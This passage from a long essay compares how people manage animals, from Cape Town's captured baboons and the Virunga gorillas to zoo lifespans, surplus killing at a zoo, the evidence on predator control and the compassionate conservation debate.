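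The authorities issued the permits on 12 November 2026 and began the capture the next morning. allAfrica's *Flowers On the Fence As Protesters Mourn Capture of Simon's Town's Baboons* (2026) describes how monitors herded the Waterfall troop into a fenced Navy camp while armed sailors kept protesters back. Trucks backed up with food in their cages, the baboons jumped in to look, and the gates shut. By Sunday the authorities had moved 44 of them to Kogelfontein, near Scarborough. Vets found one old female in very poor health and put her down. Another female evaded capture until 20 November.

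The enclosure covers 2.3 hectares, a little over 500 square metres per baboon. Vets are to give the healthy males vasectomies and the mature females contraceptive implants, so the troop will have no more young. A juvenile caught that Friday could live there for another 30 years. On the Sunday, baboons from a neighbouring troop gathered outside the wire. The two groups sat facing each other and calling until men with paintball guns fired at the baboons outside.

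### Was it a last resort?

The authorities say captivity is undesirable but was better than a cull, and that they used it only after other methods had failed. They also point out that the Waterfall baboons are now safe from the dangers of town for the first time in over a decade. James Styan defends the move in allAfrica's *Baboons, Fences and Ellen Degeneres* (2026), stressing that it followed three years of deliberation, expert advice and public consultation. The task team announced within days of the capture that the baboons were adjusting very well, but it was much too early to tell.

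The case is weakest on fencing, because managers never built a fence at Simon's Town and so can't know that one would have failed. A fence succeeded at Zwaanswyk, though that doesn't guarantee the same result with two troops that Nattrass calls highly habituated, meaning they had largely lost their fear of people. Still, managers should have tried a method that had worked nearby and had a willing funder before taking a step this hard to undo. In *The baboons are doomed, and we just missed the last chance*, Gaynor (2026) also blames welfare organisations, arguing that if they had paid for fences, three troops with 88 animals could have stayed wild.

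Welfare groups object most strongly to the ban on births. In allAfrica's *'Free of Freedom' and the Case Against Baboon Captivity* (2026), the Wildlife Animal Protection Forum of South Africa calls the plan the "functional extirpation" of the two troops, since each will die out even if all its baboons live to old age. Unlike Munyawana's elephants, which still have some calves, the Waterfall troop will get older and smaller. Luana Pasanisi, who founded a residents' group in Simon's Town, said the baboons would be "free of freedom" in reply to the claim that captivity would free them from suffering.

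*Cape baboon relocations* (Bega, 2026) reports that the SPCA opposes permanent captivity but did not challenge the Waterfall move because of that troop's particular circumstances. The SPCA will inspect the enclosure regularly, and it has warned the authorities that it will go to court if they try to use this case to justify confining other healthy troops.

Johan Hattingh and Louise du Toit object to how the authorities reached the decision. *Baboon capture came with a dodgy explanation* (Hattingh, 2026) argues that the authorities gave their ethical reasons only after the capture, and that these reasons contradict the plan's ethical framework. Nattrass replies that the critics overlook the consultation that changed the task team's mind. Both could be right, because a body can consult widely without explaining why it no longer agrees with its own plan. *Cape Town's baboons* (Hattingh, 2026)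 notes that two members of the advisory group have resigned since the capture, and calls for an open and independent ethical review before the authorities capture the second troop.

That troop, Seaforth, has 16 baboons and was still living in Simon's Town in early December. Pinnock (2026) reports in *Court challenge to stop Seaforth baboons being captured for Kogelfontein holding centre* that the EMS Foundation, an animal rights group, is preparing to ask the High Court to set aside the capture permits, which are valid until 31 January 2027.

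## Mountain gorillas and zoo animals: kept by people who value them

The people who manage mountain gorillas want them to stay where they are, unlike Cape Town's managers, who want baboons out of the suburbs. Guards follow most of the gorillas in the Virunga volcanoes during the day, vets treat them in the forest, and tourists pay large sums to sit near them. Zoos also keep animals because people want to see them and want the species to last. Human control should go best for animals in cases like these. Writers on AI often mention gorillas because the gorillas' survival depends on people.

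### From 254 gorillas to more than 600

Mountain gorillas live in two forests cut off from each other by farmland. The Virunga Massif is a chain of volcanoes where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. Its gorilla parks cover about 450 square kilometres. Bwindi, a smaller forest to the north, is mostly in Uganda.

In the 1970s the Virunga gorillas were losing their forest. Some died in snares that poachers had set for antelope, and poachers killed others to capture infants for the pet trade. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) gives population counts up to 2003, and later surveys extend them.

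| Year | Gorillas in the Virungas |
|---|---|
| 1971 | 275 |
| 1981 | 254 |
| 1989 | 320 |
| 2003 | 380 |
| 2010 | 480 |
| 2015–16 | 604 |

The last figure is a minimum because search teams miss some animals. The teams follow fresh trails to the gorillas' recent sleeping places, collect dung and identify individuals from its DNA, according to the Greater Virunga Transboundary Collaboration, through which the three countries coordinate their parks. *Carrying Capacity of the Virunga Massif for Mountain Gorillas*, a Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund article published by Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe, puts the true number at 639 to 669.

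Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) gives a world total of 1,063, which combines the Virunga count with a 2018 count in Bwindi. Mongabay's *Amid conflict and poaching tech helps boost mountain gorilla numbers* (2026) calls this an increase of more than 120% since 2010, but the 2010 count of 480 covered only the Virungas. The Virunga population grew by about 26% between the last two counts, which is still an excellent result for an animal that breeds slowly.

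A Ugandan official told Xinhua at the end of September 2026 that a new census shows further growth, although the figures have not been published. The Virungas have had no full count for a decade because of the pandemic and fighting in the region.

Mountain gorillas are still far from full recovery. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports that the International Union for Conservation of Nature gives them a recovery score of 25%, where 100% would mean healthy populations throughout their historical range. According to the assessment, recent gains could quickly disappear if protection stopped.

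### Guards, vets and tourists

Gorillas naturally fear people, so staff habituate a group by visiting it repeatedly without harming it. By 2003 researchers and park staff had habituated about 70% of the Virunga gorillas, some for research and the rest for tourism.

A separate team guards each habituated group during daylight. If a gorilla has a snare around its wrist or a serious lung infection, the guards notice and call a vet, who treats the animal in the forest. Vets generally intervene only when they think the animal might otherwise die. Gorilla Doctors' *Latest insights*, a page of field reports from the vets, describes surgery on badly wounded adult males and the rescue of an infant from a snare.

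This takes many people. Robbins and colleagues counted more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the world average for protected areas. Across the massif, that is at least 225 people, or more than one for every two gorillas. The staff also remove over 1,500 snares a year.

Tourists pay for much of mountain gorilla conservation. Nearly 20,000 of them visited gorillas in Rwanda in 2008 and brought the park service about $8 million. Rwanda has since doubled the price of a permit from $750 to $1,500, according to Africanews' *Mountain gorilla numbers are up predicts Rwanda ahead of census release* (2018). In Uganda, communities near the parks receive a share of the income, which gives them a reason to tolerate the gorillas. Robbins and colleagues think the money also helped protect gorillas during the region's wars, because all sides knew what the animals were worth.

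### Watched and unwatched groups

All the Virunga gorillas benefited from patrols and law enforcement, but only the habituated ones had daily guards and vets. Robbins and colleagues used this difference to measure the effect of the extra care. They had records of births, deaths and movements for 668 habituated gorillas between 1967 and 2008, and relied on six censuses for the others. They adjusted both sets of figures for gorillas that had become habituated or moved between habituated and unhabituated groups.

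The habituated gorillas increased by 4.1% a year, while the unhabituated ones declined by 0.7% a year. At those rates, the habituated population would double in about 17 years and the unhabituated one would shrink by about 30% in 50 years. The habituated gorillas also did better in each of the five periods between censuses, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

To estimate how much of the gap veterinary care explained, the researchers assumed that every gorilla given one of the 112 treatments would have died without it. Growth among the habituated gorillas would then have been 2.2%, so veterinary care could explain up to 40% of the gap ((4.1 − 2.2) ÷ (4.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.4). The real share is probably lower, because some of those gorillas would have recovered without treatment. The researchers attributed the rest mainly to better protection from poachers.

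The researchers reached this last conclusion by ruling out other causes, which is less reliable than measuring the effect directly. The habituated groups were not a random sample, so they may have lived in better places. The researchers found no sign that females in areas with more food bred more successfully, but they could check this only among habituated groups. Several of the researchers also worked for the organizations that run the guarding and veterinary care. Even so, the gap is so large and consistent that the care almost certainly did a great deal of good. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* (2022) reports that growth up to 2016 also came almost entirely from habituated groups, but adds that differences in vegetation may have contributed.

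Habituation has risks of its own. People killed 26 habituated gorillas during the study, about 12% of all known deaths. Militias shot 15, villagers or poachers killed eight, and three died in snares. Gorillas that get used to tourists also lose much of their fear of armed men. Another 16 died of respiratory disease, which gorillas can catch from people. Visitors are supposed to stay at least seven metres away, but thick vegetation and curious gorillas make this hard to enforce. The researchers recommended leaving some groups unhabituated.

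### More groups in the same forest

Protection worked so well that the gorillas began to run short of room. The biologist Damien Caillaud said in UC Davis' *Gorilla family feuds* that the population has been growing for almost 40 years but its habitat has not.

In *Violent encounters between social units hinder the growth*, Caillaud, Eckardt and colleagues (2020) studied 50 years of records from Karisoke, the research centre Dian Fossey founded on the Rwandan side of the Virungas. Its gorillas made up about a fifth of the Virunga population. By 2006 they lived in three very large groups of 24 to 65 animals, each with six to eight mature males. The average Virunga group has ten animals. Some of the young males then challenged ageing leaders or left with females, and the three groups split into many.

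The new groups had few places to go because fields, volcanoes and other gorillas surrounded them. Some moved south, which lowered the density of gorillas, but the density of groups stayed at two to three times its earlier level. When groups meet, the adult males may fight and sometimes kill infants from the other group.

| | 2000–2006 | 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Infants killed by gorillas, per infant per year | 0.020 | 0.090 |
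| Mature males that died of wounds from such encounters | 1 | 7 |
| Moves by females to another group or male, per female per year | 0.014 | 0.139 |

If the later risk lasted for an infant's first three years, about a quarter of infants would die by infanticide, compared with about 6% at the earlier rate. The Karisoke gorilla population was growing by about 5.1% a year in 2000 but only 2.4% in 2017. Caillaud and colleagues calculated that infanticide accounted for 57% of the drop. That figure is rough, because the early infanticide rate is based on only a few cases and the 2017 growth rate could have been anywhere from 0.4% to 4.4%.

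Crowding also seems to have reduced births. In *Cascading effects of social dynamics on the reproduction, survival, and population growth*, Morrison and colleagues (2023) found that females who changed groups once between births had their next infant 7.5 months later than those who stayed, and females who moved twice or more had theirs 18 months later. Females' reproductive success was 27% lower in 2007–2018 than in 1994–2006.

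As far as researchers could tell, the gorillas were not going hungry, unlike the elephants that Sri Lanka fenced into its parks, where the food ran out. In the 1990s, Alastair McNeilage estimated that the Virungas could support a little over 600 gorillas. The population has passed that number, but at Karisoke conflict slowed its growth before any clear shortage of food did. The Fossey Fund also reports more serious stomach illness in the area that had filled up fastest, where a parasite common in pigs has become dominant. Stress may contribute to the illness, since an encounter between groups can raise a gorilla's stress hormones up to eightfold.

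The park boundary is only part of the explanation. *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas* (2016) notes that gorillas ganged up on others only after many of them had begun living in groups with several adult males. The large groups and the ageing leaders also mattered, and no manager planned either. But the new groups could have spread out farther and met less often if there had been no farmland on one side.

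Guards can keep poachers out and vets can stitch wounds, but neither can make the forest bigger. Rwanda plans to restore parts of its gorilla park that became farmland between the 1950s and the 1970s. This should relieve some of the crowding, but the people who farm that land now would have to leave.

Making room for gorillas has hurt people before. The Batwa lived in these forests by hunting and gathering until governments turned the forests into strict reserves, under the same policy that gave the gorillas guards and doctors. Uganda evicted the Batwa from Bwindi and from Mgahinga, its part of the Virungas, when it made both national parks in 1991. Many became landless labourers on nearby farms.

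### Lifespan in zoos

Zoos remove almost all the dangers that gorillas still face in the forest. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of more than 50 mammal species. It measured how long males and females lived, how likely they were to die before old age, when ageing began to raise their risk of death, and how quickly that risk then rose.

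In 84% of the species studied, mammals lived longer in zoos than in the wild. The benefit was greatest for species with a fast pace of life, which breed early and often and usually die young. This is probably because predators, hunger and disease kill more of these animals in the wild than they do of long-lived species, so these animals gain more when a zoo removes those dangers.

Zoos have also become better at keeping animals alive. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* (2023) covers four species, including bottlenose dolphins, harbour seals and polar bears. Before 1990, their life expectancy was broadly similar in zoos and in the wild, except that polar bears already lived longer in zoos. In recent years, their life expectancy in zoos has been about 1.7 to 3.6 times that in the wild. Old zoo records can therefore make today's zoos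 look worse than they are.

Animals that live longer in zoos may still be less healthy. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (2026) compared 305 king penguins in zoos with 1,895 in the wild. Half of the zoo penguins lived past about 20.7 years, compared with 13.5 years for the wild ones. But chemical marks on their DNA, which scientists use to estimate how much a body has aged, made the zoo penguins look older than wild penguins of the same age. They seem to live longer because the zoo protects them from starvation and predators, even though their bodies age faster.

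### Elephants, the exception

Elephants did much worse in zoos than the general pattern would suggest. *Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared African females in European zoos with a population in Amboseli, a park in Kenya, and Asian females in those zoos with a population that hauled timber for a government logging operation in Myanmar. The data covered more than 4,500 elephants, according to National Geographic's *Wild Elephants Live Longer Than Their Zoo Counterparts* (2008).

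| Females | Median lifespan in years |
|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 17 |
| African, Amboseli, counting deaths caused by people | 36 |
| African, Amboseli, natural deaths only | 56 |
| Asian, born in zoos | 19 |
| Asian, Myanmar timber operation | 42 |

African and Asian elephants died early in zoos for different reasons. National Geographic's *Zoo elephants die much earlier than wild ones* reports that young African elephants survived about as well in zoos as in Amboseli, but adult females died much earlier. Among Asian elephants, newborns in zoos died at twice the rate of those in Myanmar, and Clubb suspected that something had gone wrong very early in their lives. The zoo populations needed new elephants from outside to sustain their numbers.

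Amboseli is a demanding standard because its elephants are unusually well protected. Zoos might have looked better in a comparison with elephants living among Sri Lanka's farms. The zoo records also went back to 1960, so they include many elephants whose keepers knew less than today's keepers. Zoos have since built larger enclosures and kept more elephants in family groups, but elephants live so long that nobody will know for decades how much these changes have lengthened their lives.

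The Myanmar figure is the most informative because those elephants also belong to people, who make them work. Human control therefore cannot by itself explain why zoo elephants died so young. The Myanmar elephants live in forest and move around a good deal, which few zoo elephants can do. An elephant under human control apparently has a much better chance of a long life if it can still live somewhat as wild elephants do.

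### Breeding and surplus animals

An animal that survives and breeds well creates a different problem for a zoo, because its young need space too. Many zoos belong to breeding programmes. A coordinator keeps a family tree of a species across dozens of zoos and recommends which animals should breed, to avoid inbreeding and match births to the available places.

Keepers can separate males from females or use contraceptive implants. Both can cause the problems already seen with South Africa's elephants, which may lose the ability to breed and go for years without calves. Some zoos therefore let their animals breed and find places for the offspring elsewhere. When there are no places left, a few zoos kill healthy animals.

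In July 2025, the zoo in Nuremberg, Germany, killed 12 healthy baboons. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Hunderte Anzeigen* (2026) reports that the zoo's enclosure was meant for 25 baboons plus their young but held more than 40.

The zoo blamed crowding, which it said had led to more fights and injuries. It said it had tried contraception without success, had already sent some baboons to other zoos, and could not find suitable places for the rest. The animal protection group Pro Wildlife replied that the zoo had caused the problem by letting the baboons breed for years with nowhere to put their offspring.

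Both sides have a point. By 2025 the zoo had few good options, and leaving the group to fight would also have been cruel. But a zoo knows how many animals its enclosure can hold and can see years ahead that a group will outgrow it. If this zoo could neither limit births nor find homes for the young, it should have stopped the group from growing while there was still room. South African reserves that put off contraception until they had too many elephants made much the same mistake.

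The legal dispute was still open a year later. *Getötete Paviane im Nürnberger Tiergarten* (2026), from the news site inFranken, says that hundreds of criminal complaints were pending and that the zoo hoped for a trial. German law forbids killing a vertebrate without a reasonable cause, and a trial could settle whether lack of space counts as one. inFranken's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Tiergarten Nürnberg* (2026) reports that critics made new accusations the same month because seven of nine baboon infants had died. The zoo defended its conduct. The deaths are worrying, but infants of many species often die in the wild too, so the number alone does not prove bad care.

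Mountain gorillas face no such policy, partly because only about a thousand exist, so it is worth sending an expedition with a vet to save one. A zoo that values its baboons mainly as a breeding group can kill a dozen of them and still have a breeding group.

### Which animals do well

Pace of life partly explains the difference between species, because animals that usually die young in the wild gain the most years from care. It does not explain why some animals with plenty of food and no predators spend hours walking the same loop.

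Clubb and Mason (2003), in *Captivity effects on wide-ranging carnivores*, used data from more than 1,200 studies to compare how 35 carnivore species live in the wild with their pacing and infant deaths in captivity. The farther a species ranged in the wild, the more it paced in captivity and the more of its infants died there. Polar bears, whose range in the wild was about a million times the size of a typical enclosure, were among the worst off. They paced for about a quarter of the day, and 65% of their infants died. Yet polar bears in zoos have outlived wild ones for as long as the marine mammal records go back, so comparing lifespans alone would not have revealed the problem. Clubb and Mason concluded that zoos should either greatly improve how they keep wide-ranging carnivores or phase them out.

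A comparison across species cannot prove that a large range causes pacing, because wide-ranging carnivores differ from others in many ways. They may, for instance, hunt differently or need more energy. Later research confirmed the link with pacing, especially for species that chase their prey over long distances, but left it uncertain why infants die more often in some species than in others.

In *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, Bandeli, Mellor and Kroshko (2023) tested eight traits that go with a large range to see which predicted welfare problems in captive carnivores. They used records of early deaths among 13,518 captive animals, along with other evidence. The trait that predicted them was an itinerant way of life, in which an animal keeps moving on instead of covering the same ground each day.

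If that is right, doubling the size of a polar bear's enclosure may help less than its keepers hope, because the bear will soon know every corner of it. Opening several linked enclosures in turn might help more, since the bear would at least have somewhere else to go. Species that naturally stay in one place should find a good enclosure much easier to live in, provided they have suitable company and something to do.

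Mountain gorillas have a further advantage over any zoo animal because their managers care for them in the forest, so they still choose their own food, companions and route each day. Elephants are at a disadvantage in a zoo because they already live long lives in the wild and travel widely when they can.

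## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Managers in all five cases mostly avoided killing but wanted different things from their animals. The table compares the cases, with mountain gorillas and zoo animals in separate rows because they fared so differently.

| Case | What the manager wanted | Method | What happened to individuals | What happened to the population | Cost | What stops the manager from killing |
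|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka's elephants | Elephants in parks, away from farms | Moving, drives, fences, holding grounds | 5 of 12 moved males died; fenced-in herds starved | Up 27% in about a decade | 2.4 million rupees a year for a park to support one more elephant | Government policy, though villagers still kill many |
| America's wild horses | Fewer horses on public land | Roundups, adoption, lifelong holding | Lost their bands and their land; those in holding get food and water | Over three times the maximum on the range; about 58,000 in holding | $101 million for holding in fiscal 2024 | A clause that Congress usually renews each year |
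| South Africa's fenced elephants | Herds that fit the reserve | Birth control | Families stay together but have fewer calves | Slower growth | 880–1,000 rand per elephant per year (2005) | Rules that put nonlethal methods first; public opposition |
| Cape Town's baboons | No baboons in the suburbs | Rangers, fences, an enclosure | Chased daily; 44 confined for life | From 360 to over 600 in 24 years; the confined troop will die out | About 70 rangers a day; R27 million for fences and sanctuary buildings | Public opposition, though the plan allows some killing |
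| Mountain gorillas | More gorillas in the forest | Guards, vets, tourism | Better protection from poachers and disease; more infants killed by other gorillas | More than doubled in the Virungas since 1981 | At least 225 field staff | The manager's own aims, rarity, tourist income |
| Zoo animals | Animals to show and breed | Enclosures, vets, planned breeding | Most species live longer; elephants die young and polar bears pace | Limited to the places available | Enclosure space | Visitors; in Germany, a law that requires a reasonable cause |

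Five patterns run through most of these rows, and all of them have exceptions.

### Programmes that succeed while the animals do badly

Managers judge a method by whether it gets them what they want, which may have little to do with how the animals fare. Capturing the Waterfall troop ended Cape Town's trouble with those baboons, but the baboons lost their freedom and the chance to have more young. The Colorado roundup achieved its purpose by removing 880 horses from the land, regardless of what happened to the bands they had lived in. A zoo can truthfully report that a polar bear lived a long life even if it spent a quarter of each day pacing.

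Researchers often adopt the manager's measure too. In *Carnivore conservation needs evidence-based livestock protection*, van Eeden, Eklund and colleagues (2018) combined four reviews of ways to stop predators from killing livestock. They called a method effective if fewer livestock died or fewer predators got into the enclosures. A fence therefore counts as equally effective whether the wolf it keeps out finds a deer or goes hungry.

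Sri Lanka's elephants are an exception in two ways. Relocating and driving them failed even by the wildlife department's own standard, while the newer village fences protect crops and still leave the elephants most of their range. Mountain gorillas are a partial exception. Their managers want each animal alive, so the managers' success is usually good for the gorilla. But the rate of infant killing at Karisoke more than quadrupled while the Virunga population kept growing.

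### Killing as a fallback

Most of these managers can still kill the animals they manage. The 1971 Act requires the American government to destroy healthy horses that nobody wants, South African authorities are planning culls, and Cape Town's plan allows managers to kill baboons that get past the northern fence. Nuremberg's zoo killed baboons when it could not find places for them elsewhere. In Sri Lanka, villagers do most of the killing, and the wildlife department cannot control them. Mountain gorillas are the clearest exception, because although they are short of room, Rwanda's response is to expand their park.

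Having killing as a fallback may also weaken the search for something better. *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* (Wallach, Batavia and colleagues, 2020) argues that once killing becomes normal, managers lose the motivation to invest in alternatives. South African reserves that put off birth control until they were full fit that argument, but America's wild horses do not. Taking away the option to kill does not by itself produce a good alternative. Congress has barred the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) from killing healthy horses for most of the past few decades, yet the agency has done little with birth control because feeding the horses it holds in captivity uses up the money.

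### Who restrains the manager

In most of the cases, people other than the managers keep the animals alive. Horse advocates persuade Congress to renew the clause that protects the animals. Public opposition helped end Kruger's culls, and consultation with outside groups preceded the decision to confine Cape Town's baboons instead of killing them. Tourists pay for much of the gorillas' protection, although the people who run the parks would want the gorillas alive anyway.

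Outsiders can also work against the animals' interests. Sri Lanka keeps catching elephants because of frightened villagers and the politicians who answer to them, and ranchers press for fewer horses. In Nuremberg, outsiders' criminal complaints came too late to save the baboons that were killed.

Even successful pressure on an agency may change only its methods. Wildlife Services, a branch of the US Department of Agriculture, deals with wild animals that cause damage, and for years it has used spring-loaded devices that spray cyanide into the mouth of an animal that tugs the bait. The Center for Biological Diversity's *"Cyanide Bombs" Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (2026) credits lawsuits and local opposition with curtailing the agency's work in several states, including California, Idaho and Texas. The devices killed 202 animals in 2025, down from 4,664 the year before,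 but the agency's total kill of native animals was about the same as in the previous three years. In 2026 the Bureau of Land Management also lifted its 2024 ban on using the devices on its land.

### What a more capable manager could fix

Ignorance caused a great deal of harm in these cases. Kruger's managers did not realise that orphaned males would need older bulls. Sri Lanka's officials did not foresee that males would set off for home, or that herds would crowd against a new fence and starve. Keepers built enclosures for polar bears without knowing that the animals might need to keep moving. A manager who understood elephants and bears much better could have avoided at least some of this harm.

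In other cases the managers knew enough. Cape Town's rangers chase baboons off low ground because they know baboons want to be there. The BLM knows roundups split up bands. Nuremberg's zoo knew its enclosure was filling up, and Sri Lanka's wildlife department planned another holding ground after accepting that such places do nothing for conservation. In these cases people wanted the same land as the animals, or the remedy cost more than anyone would pay. Better knowledge can ease such a conflict but doesn't remove it. The Zwaanswyk fence, for example, eased one by letting baboons feed right up to the wires.

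Some of the ignorance was also avoidable. According to van Eeden and colleagues, many widely used ways of protecting livestock have never had a controlled test, even though such tests are possible. In the high plains of Chile, 11 owners of llamas and alpacas took part in a randomised trial of flashing lights, in which the herds with lights and the herds without them later switched roles. Managers elsewhere could have run similar trials, but mostly did not. A more capable manager would find it easier to learn what animals need, but it would still have to want to learn this.

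### Limits on space and numbers

All the managers limit space, numbers or both, even those who take good care of their animals. BLM sets a maximum for every herd, Munyawana's managers limit how many calves are born, Cape Town's plan caps the number of baboons, and zoo coordinators match births to available places. Nobody has set a maximum for mountain gorillas, but farmland surrounds their forest. Sri Lanka doesn't cap its elephant population, which is growing, but the Presidential Committee expected elephants to disappear from any land that people fully develop.

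Good care tends to make crowding worse, because more animals survive while the land stays the same size. Eventually the manager has to find more land, prevent births, move animals out or kill some. Rwanda's plan to enlarge its gorilla park is the main example of adding land, and it requires farmers to give up their fields.

### The animals missing from these cases

The five patterns describe only animals that someone has decided to spare. They leave out exterminated species, as well as animals that people routinely kill and for which few would design birth control or lifelong care.

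Killing has been and remains the main way of managing wild vertebrates, according to *Mitigating Human Impacts on Wild Animal Welfare*. People kill many millions, possibly billions, of rats and mice as pests every year. American ranchers kill an estimated 500,000 coyotes a year, and a single South African farmer can kill 50 jackals.

Official American figures seem to show otherwise. USDA APHIS reports that in fiscal 2025 its Wildlife Services program encountered about 28.1 million animals that were causing or threatening damage. The program dispersed 25.2 million of them (89.7%) and killed about 2.83 million (10.1%).

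Those proportions are a poor guide to an individual animal's chances, because a large share of the dispersed animals are birds in flocks. In 2021 the agency dispersed 25 million animals, and according to The Spokesman-Review, 15.6 million of them were starlings, ring-billed gulls and lesser snow geese. A flock that workers scare off a runway may return the next day and be counted again, whereas a killed animal is counted only once. Many of the dispersed birds may also have suffered only a fright, so "nonlethal" here means something far milder than life in a holding pen.

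Animals classified as invasive made up 86.7% of those the agency killed in fiscal 2025. The other 375,616 were native, and the Center for Biological Diversity lists 61,266 coyotes, 23,421 beavers and 324 gray wolves among them. The agency also killed more than 2,400 animals by accident, including 518 river otters and two endangered wolves.

An animal's label depends on where it lives and what people there want. A coyote in Denver is supposed to be safe unless it behaves aggressively towards people, while a coyote near a flock of sheep may be shot on sight. An Act of Congress protects wild horses in the United States, but Wallach and colleagues mention conservationists who defend shooting wild horses from the air.

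Labels can also change. Beausoleil (2020), in *I Am a Compassionate Conservation Welfare Scientist*, notes that people may value a rare animal less once it has recovered, especially if it gets in their way. The paper's example is the kaka, a parrot that conservationists restored to Wellington, New Zealand, where its growing numbers now inconvenience some residents. Mountain gorillas are protected partly because they are rare, so their position could weaken if they ever became common, though that is a long way off.

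Psychology helps to explain which animals people spare. *Compassionate Conservation Clashes With Conservation Biology* (Griffin, Callen and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments on empathy between humans, which found that people give more to one identified victim than to a group, and more to those who are familiar or belong to their own group. Griffin and colleagues expect the same bias to favour animals that resemble us. The five cases fit this well. Apart from the zoo birds, nearly all the animals are large mammals, and many have names.

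### Killing predators compared with other methods

Predator control offers the best comparison of lethal and nonlethal methods, because managers use both and can count the dead livestock. The evidence is still limited. Of the more than 27,000 candidate studies screened by the four reviews that van Eeden and colleagues combined, only 114 passed. One of the four, *Limited evidence on the effectiveness of interventions to reduce livestock predation* (Eklund, López-Bao and colleagues, 2017), found that 21 studies, or 3.7% of the publications reviewed, compared cases with controls.

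Three nonlethal methods had repeatedly worked in good tests: guardian animals, livestock enclosures, and *fladry*, a line of flags around a pasture to keep out wolves, which are reluctant to cross it. Studies of nonlethal methods also generally met higher standards of evidence than studies of killing. Killing could therefore be more effective than the evidence shows, but after more than 40 years of research, its supporters should have better evidence.

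Nonlethal methods vary a lot in how well they work, and relocating predators is one of the least effective. Holland, Larson and Powell (2018), in *Characterizing conflict between humans and big cats Panthera spp*, reviewed 186 articles on lions, tigers, leopards, jaguars and snow leopards, of which 39 evaluated a method. They counted how often researchers who had tested a method recommended it. Better livestock husbandry was recommended in 10 of 14 articles and compensation for farmers in 9 of 14, but hunting in only 1 of 5 and relocation in 1 of 7. Guard dogs were also recommended in only 1 of 7, although guardian animals have had good results elsewhere. The numbers are small and a recommendation is a crude measure of success, but the result for relocation is consistent with what happened to Sri Lanka's elephants.

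The best recent study of killing wolves found that it reduces livestock losses slightly. Merz, Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Elusive effects of legalized wolf hunting on human-wolf interactions*, compared counties in four northwestern states between 2005 and 2021, before and after public wolf hunting began in some of them. Each additional wolf killed by hunters was associated with about 1.8% fewer livestock losses. Counties lost three animals a year on average, so hunters would have to kill roughly 20 wolves to save one cow or sheep. Hunting did not reduce the number of wolves that government agents killed. Some statistical models showed no effect on livestock losses, and the researchers had no reliable county counts of wolves.

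Killing particular wolves near the farms they attack may work better. *Killing wolves to prevent predation on livestock* cites one study that found that government trapping and shooting had a strong local effect, but reports that most tests of lethal methods found no effect or higher losses afterwards. According to its full title, killing wolves may also protect one farm but harm the neighbours.

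Farmers have tended to be more confident than the evidence warrants. In a 1981 survey of 859 British livestock farmers, cited in *The Animal Welfare Consequences and Moral Implications*, 69% believed that shooting foxes prevented losses. One reason may be that a farm with an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whatever the farmer does, so shooting foxes after a bad year seems to work.

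The same mistake can mislead researchers. In *Robust inference and errors in studies of wildlife control*, Treves and Khorozyan (2025) ran simulations to see how often different study designs find effects that don't exist. Assuming that half the methods tested work, they calculated the share of positive findings that are false as α ÷ (α + power), where α is the chance of reporting a nonexistent effect and power is the chance of detecting a real one. When the amount of killing depended on earlier losses, a before-and-after comparison without random assignment reported a nonexistent effect just over half the time. Even with perfect power, about a third of its positive findings would be false (0.515 ÷ 1.515 ≈ 0.34). In trials that assigned treatments at random and later swapped them, the average was 5–7%. About three-quarters of the studies in one review of North American and European methods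 had no random assignment.

Treves also co-wrote the synthesis by van Eeden and colleagues, so these sources are not fully independent. But the statistical problem exists regardless of who points it out, and it also affects studies of nonlethal methods. On present evidence, a farmer who wants to lose fewer sheep should try a good enclosure before shooting predators.

### Whether nonlethal means kind

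A nonlethal method may still be cruel. Conservationists have argued about this since the *compassionate conservation* movement proposed four principles: that people should first do no harm, that individual animals matter, that all wildlife deserves consideration whether or not it is native, rare or useful, and that people should seek to coexist peacefully with animals. The movement's supporters generally oppose killing animals to protect other species.

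Wallach and colleagues, who belong to the movement, base their case on personhood. They define a person as someone who is owed respect and whom nobody may treat merely as a means, and they hold that every sentient animal is a person. They reconstruct their critics' main argument in four steps: conservation aims to protect biodiversity, which means native species; actions towards nonhuman animals are appropriate if that aim requires them; harming nonhuman animals is sometimes required; so harming them can be appropriate. Without the word "nonhuman", the argument would also justify killing people to save a rare bird, since people do more damage to rare birds than any other animal does, and the critics would never do that. Wallach and colleagues see this as unjustified favouritism towards humans. Critics can reply that humans have a higher moral status, but then they have to explain why.

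The critics' stronger argument is that more animals may suffer and die if nobody kills the foxes and cats that people brought to Australia, because those predators will go on killing native animals. Griffin and colleagues argue that a strict rule against doing harm can lead to doing nothing while species disappear. Wallach and colleagues answer that few lethal programmes monitor their results and that many have failed or made extinction more likely. Their answer is a good reason to demand evidence from each programme, but not to reject a cull that has been shown to work.

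In *Compassionate Conservation is indistinguishable from traditional forms of conservation in practice*, Bobier and Allen (2022) think compassionate and traditional conservationists mainly disagree about which methods cause least harm. Even the philosopher Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, allowed overriding the rights of a few to spare many others an equal harm. In Regan's example, rescuers may kill one trapped miner if that is the only way to save fifty. Bobier and Allen apply this principle to an island where managers released two dingoes to kill 300 goats that were eating the vegetation every other animal needed.

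This explains why a believer in animal rights might accept some culls, but it doesn't settle the dispute. In Bobier and Allen's comparison, someone who follows Regan would refuse to put down a mortally wounded bird, while someone who only wants to reduce suffering would do it. The two can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether death harms the bird.

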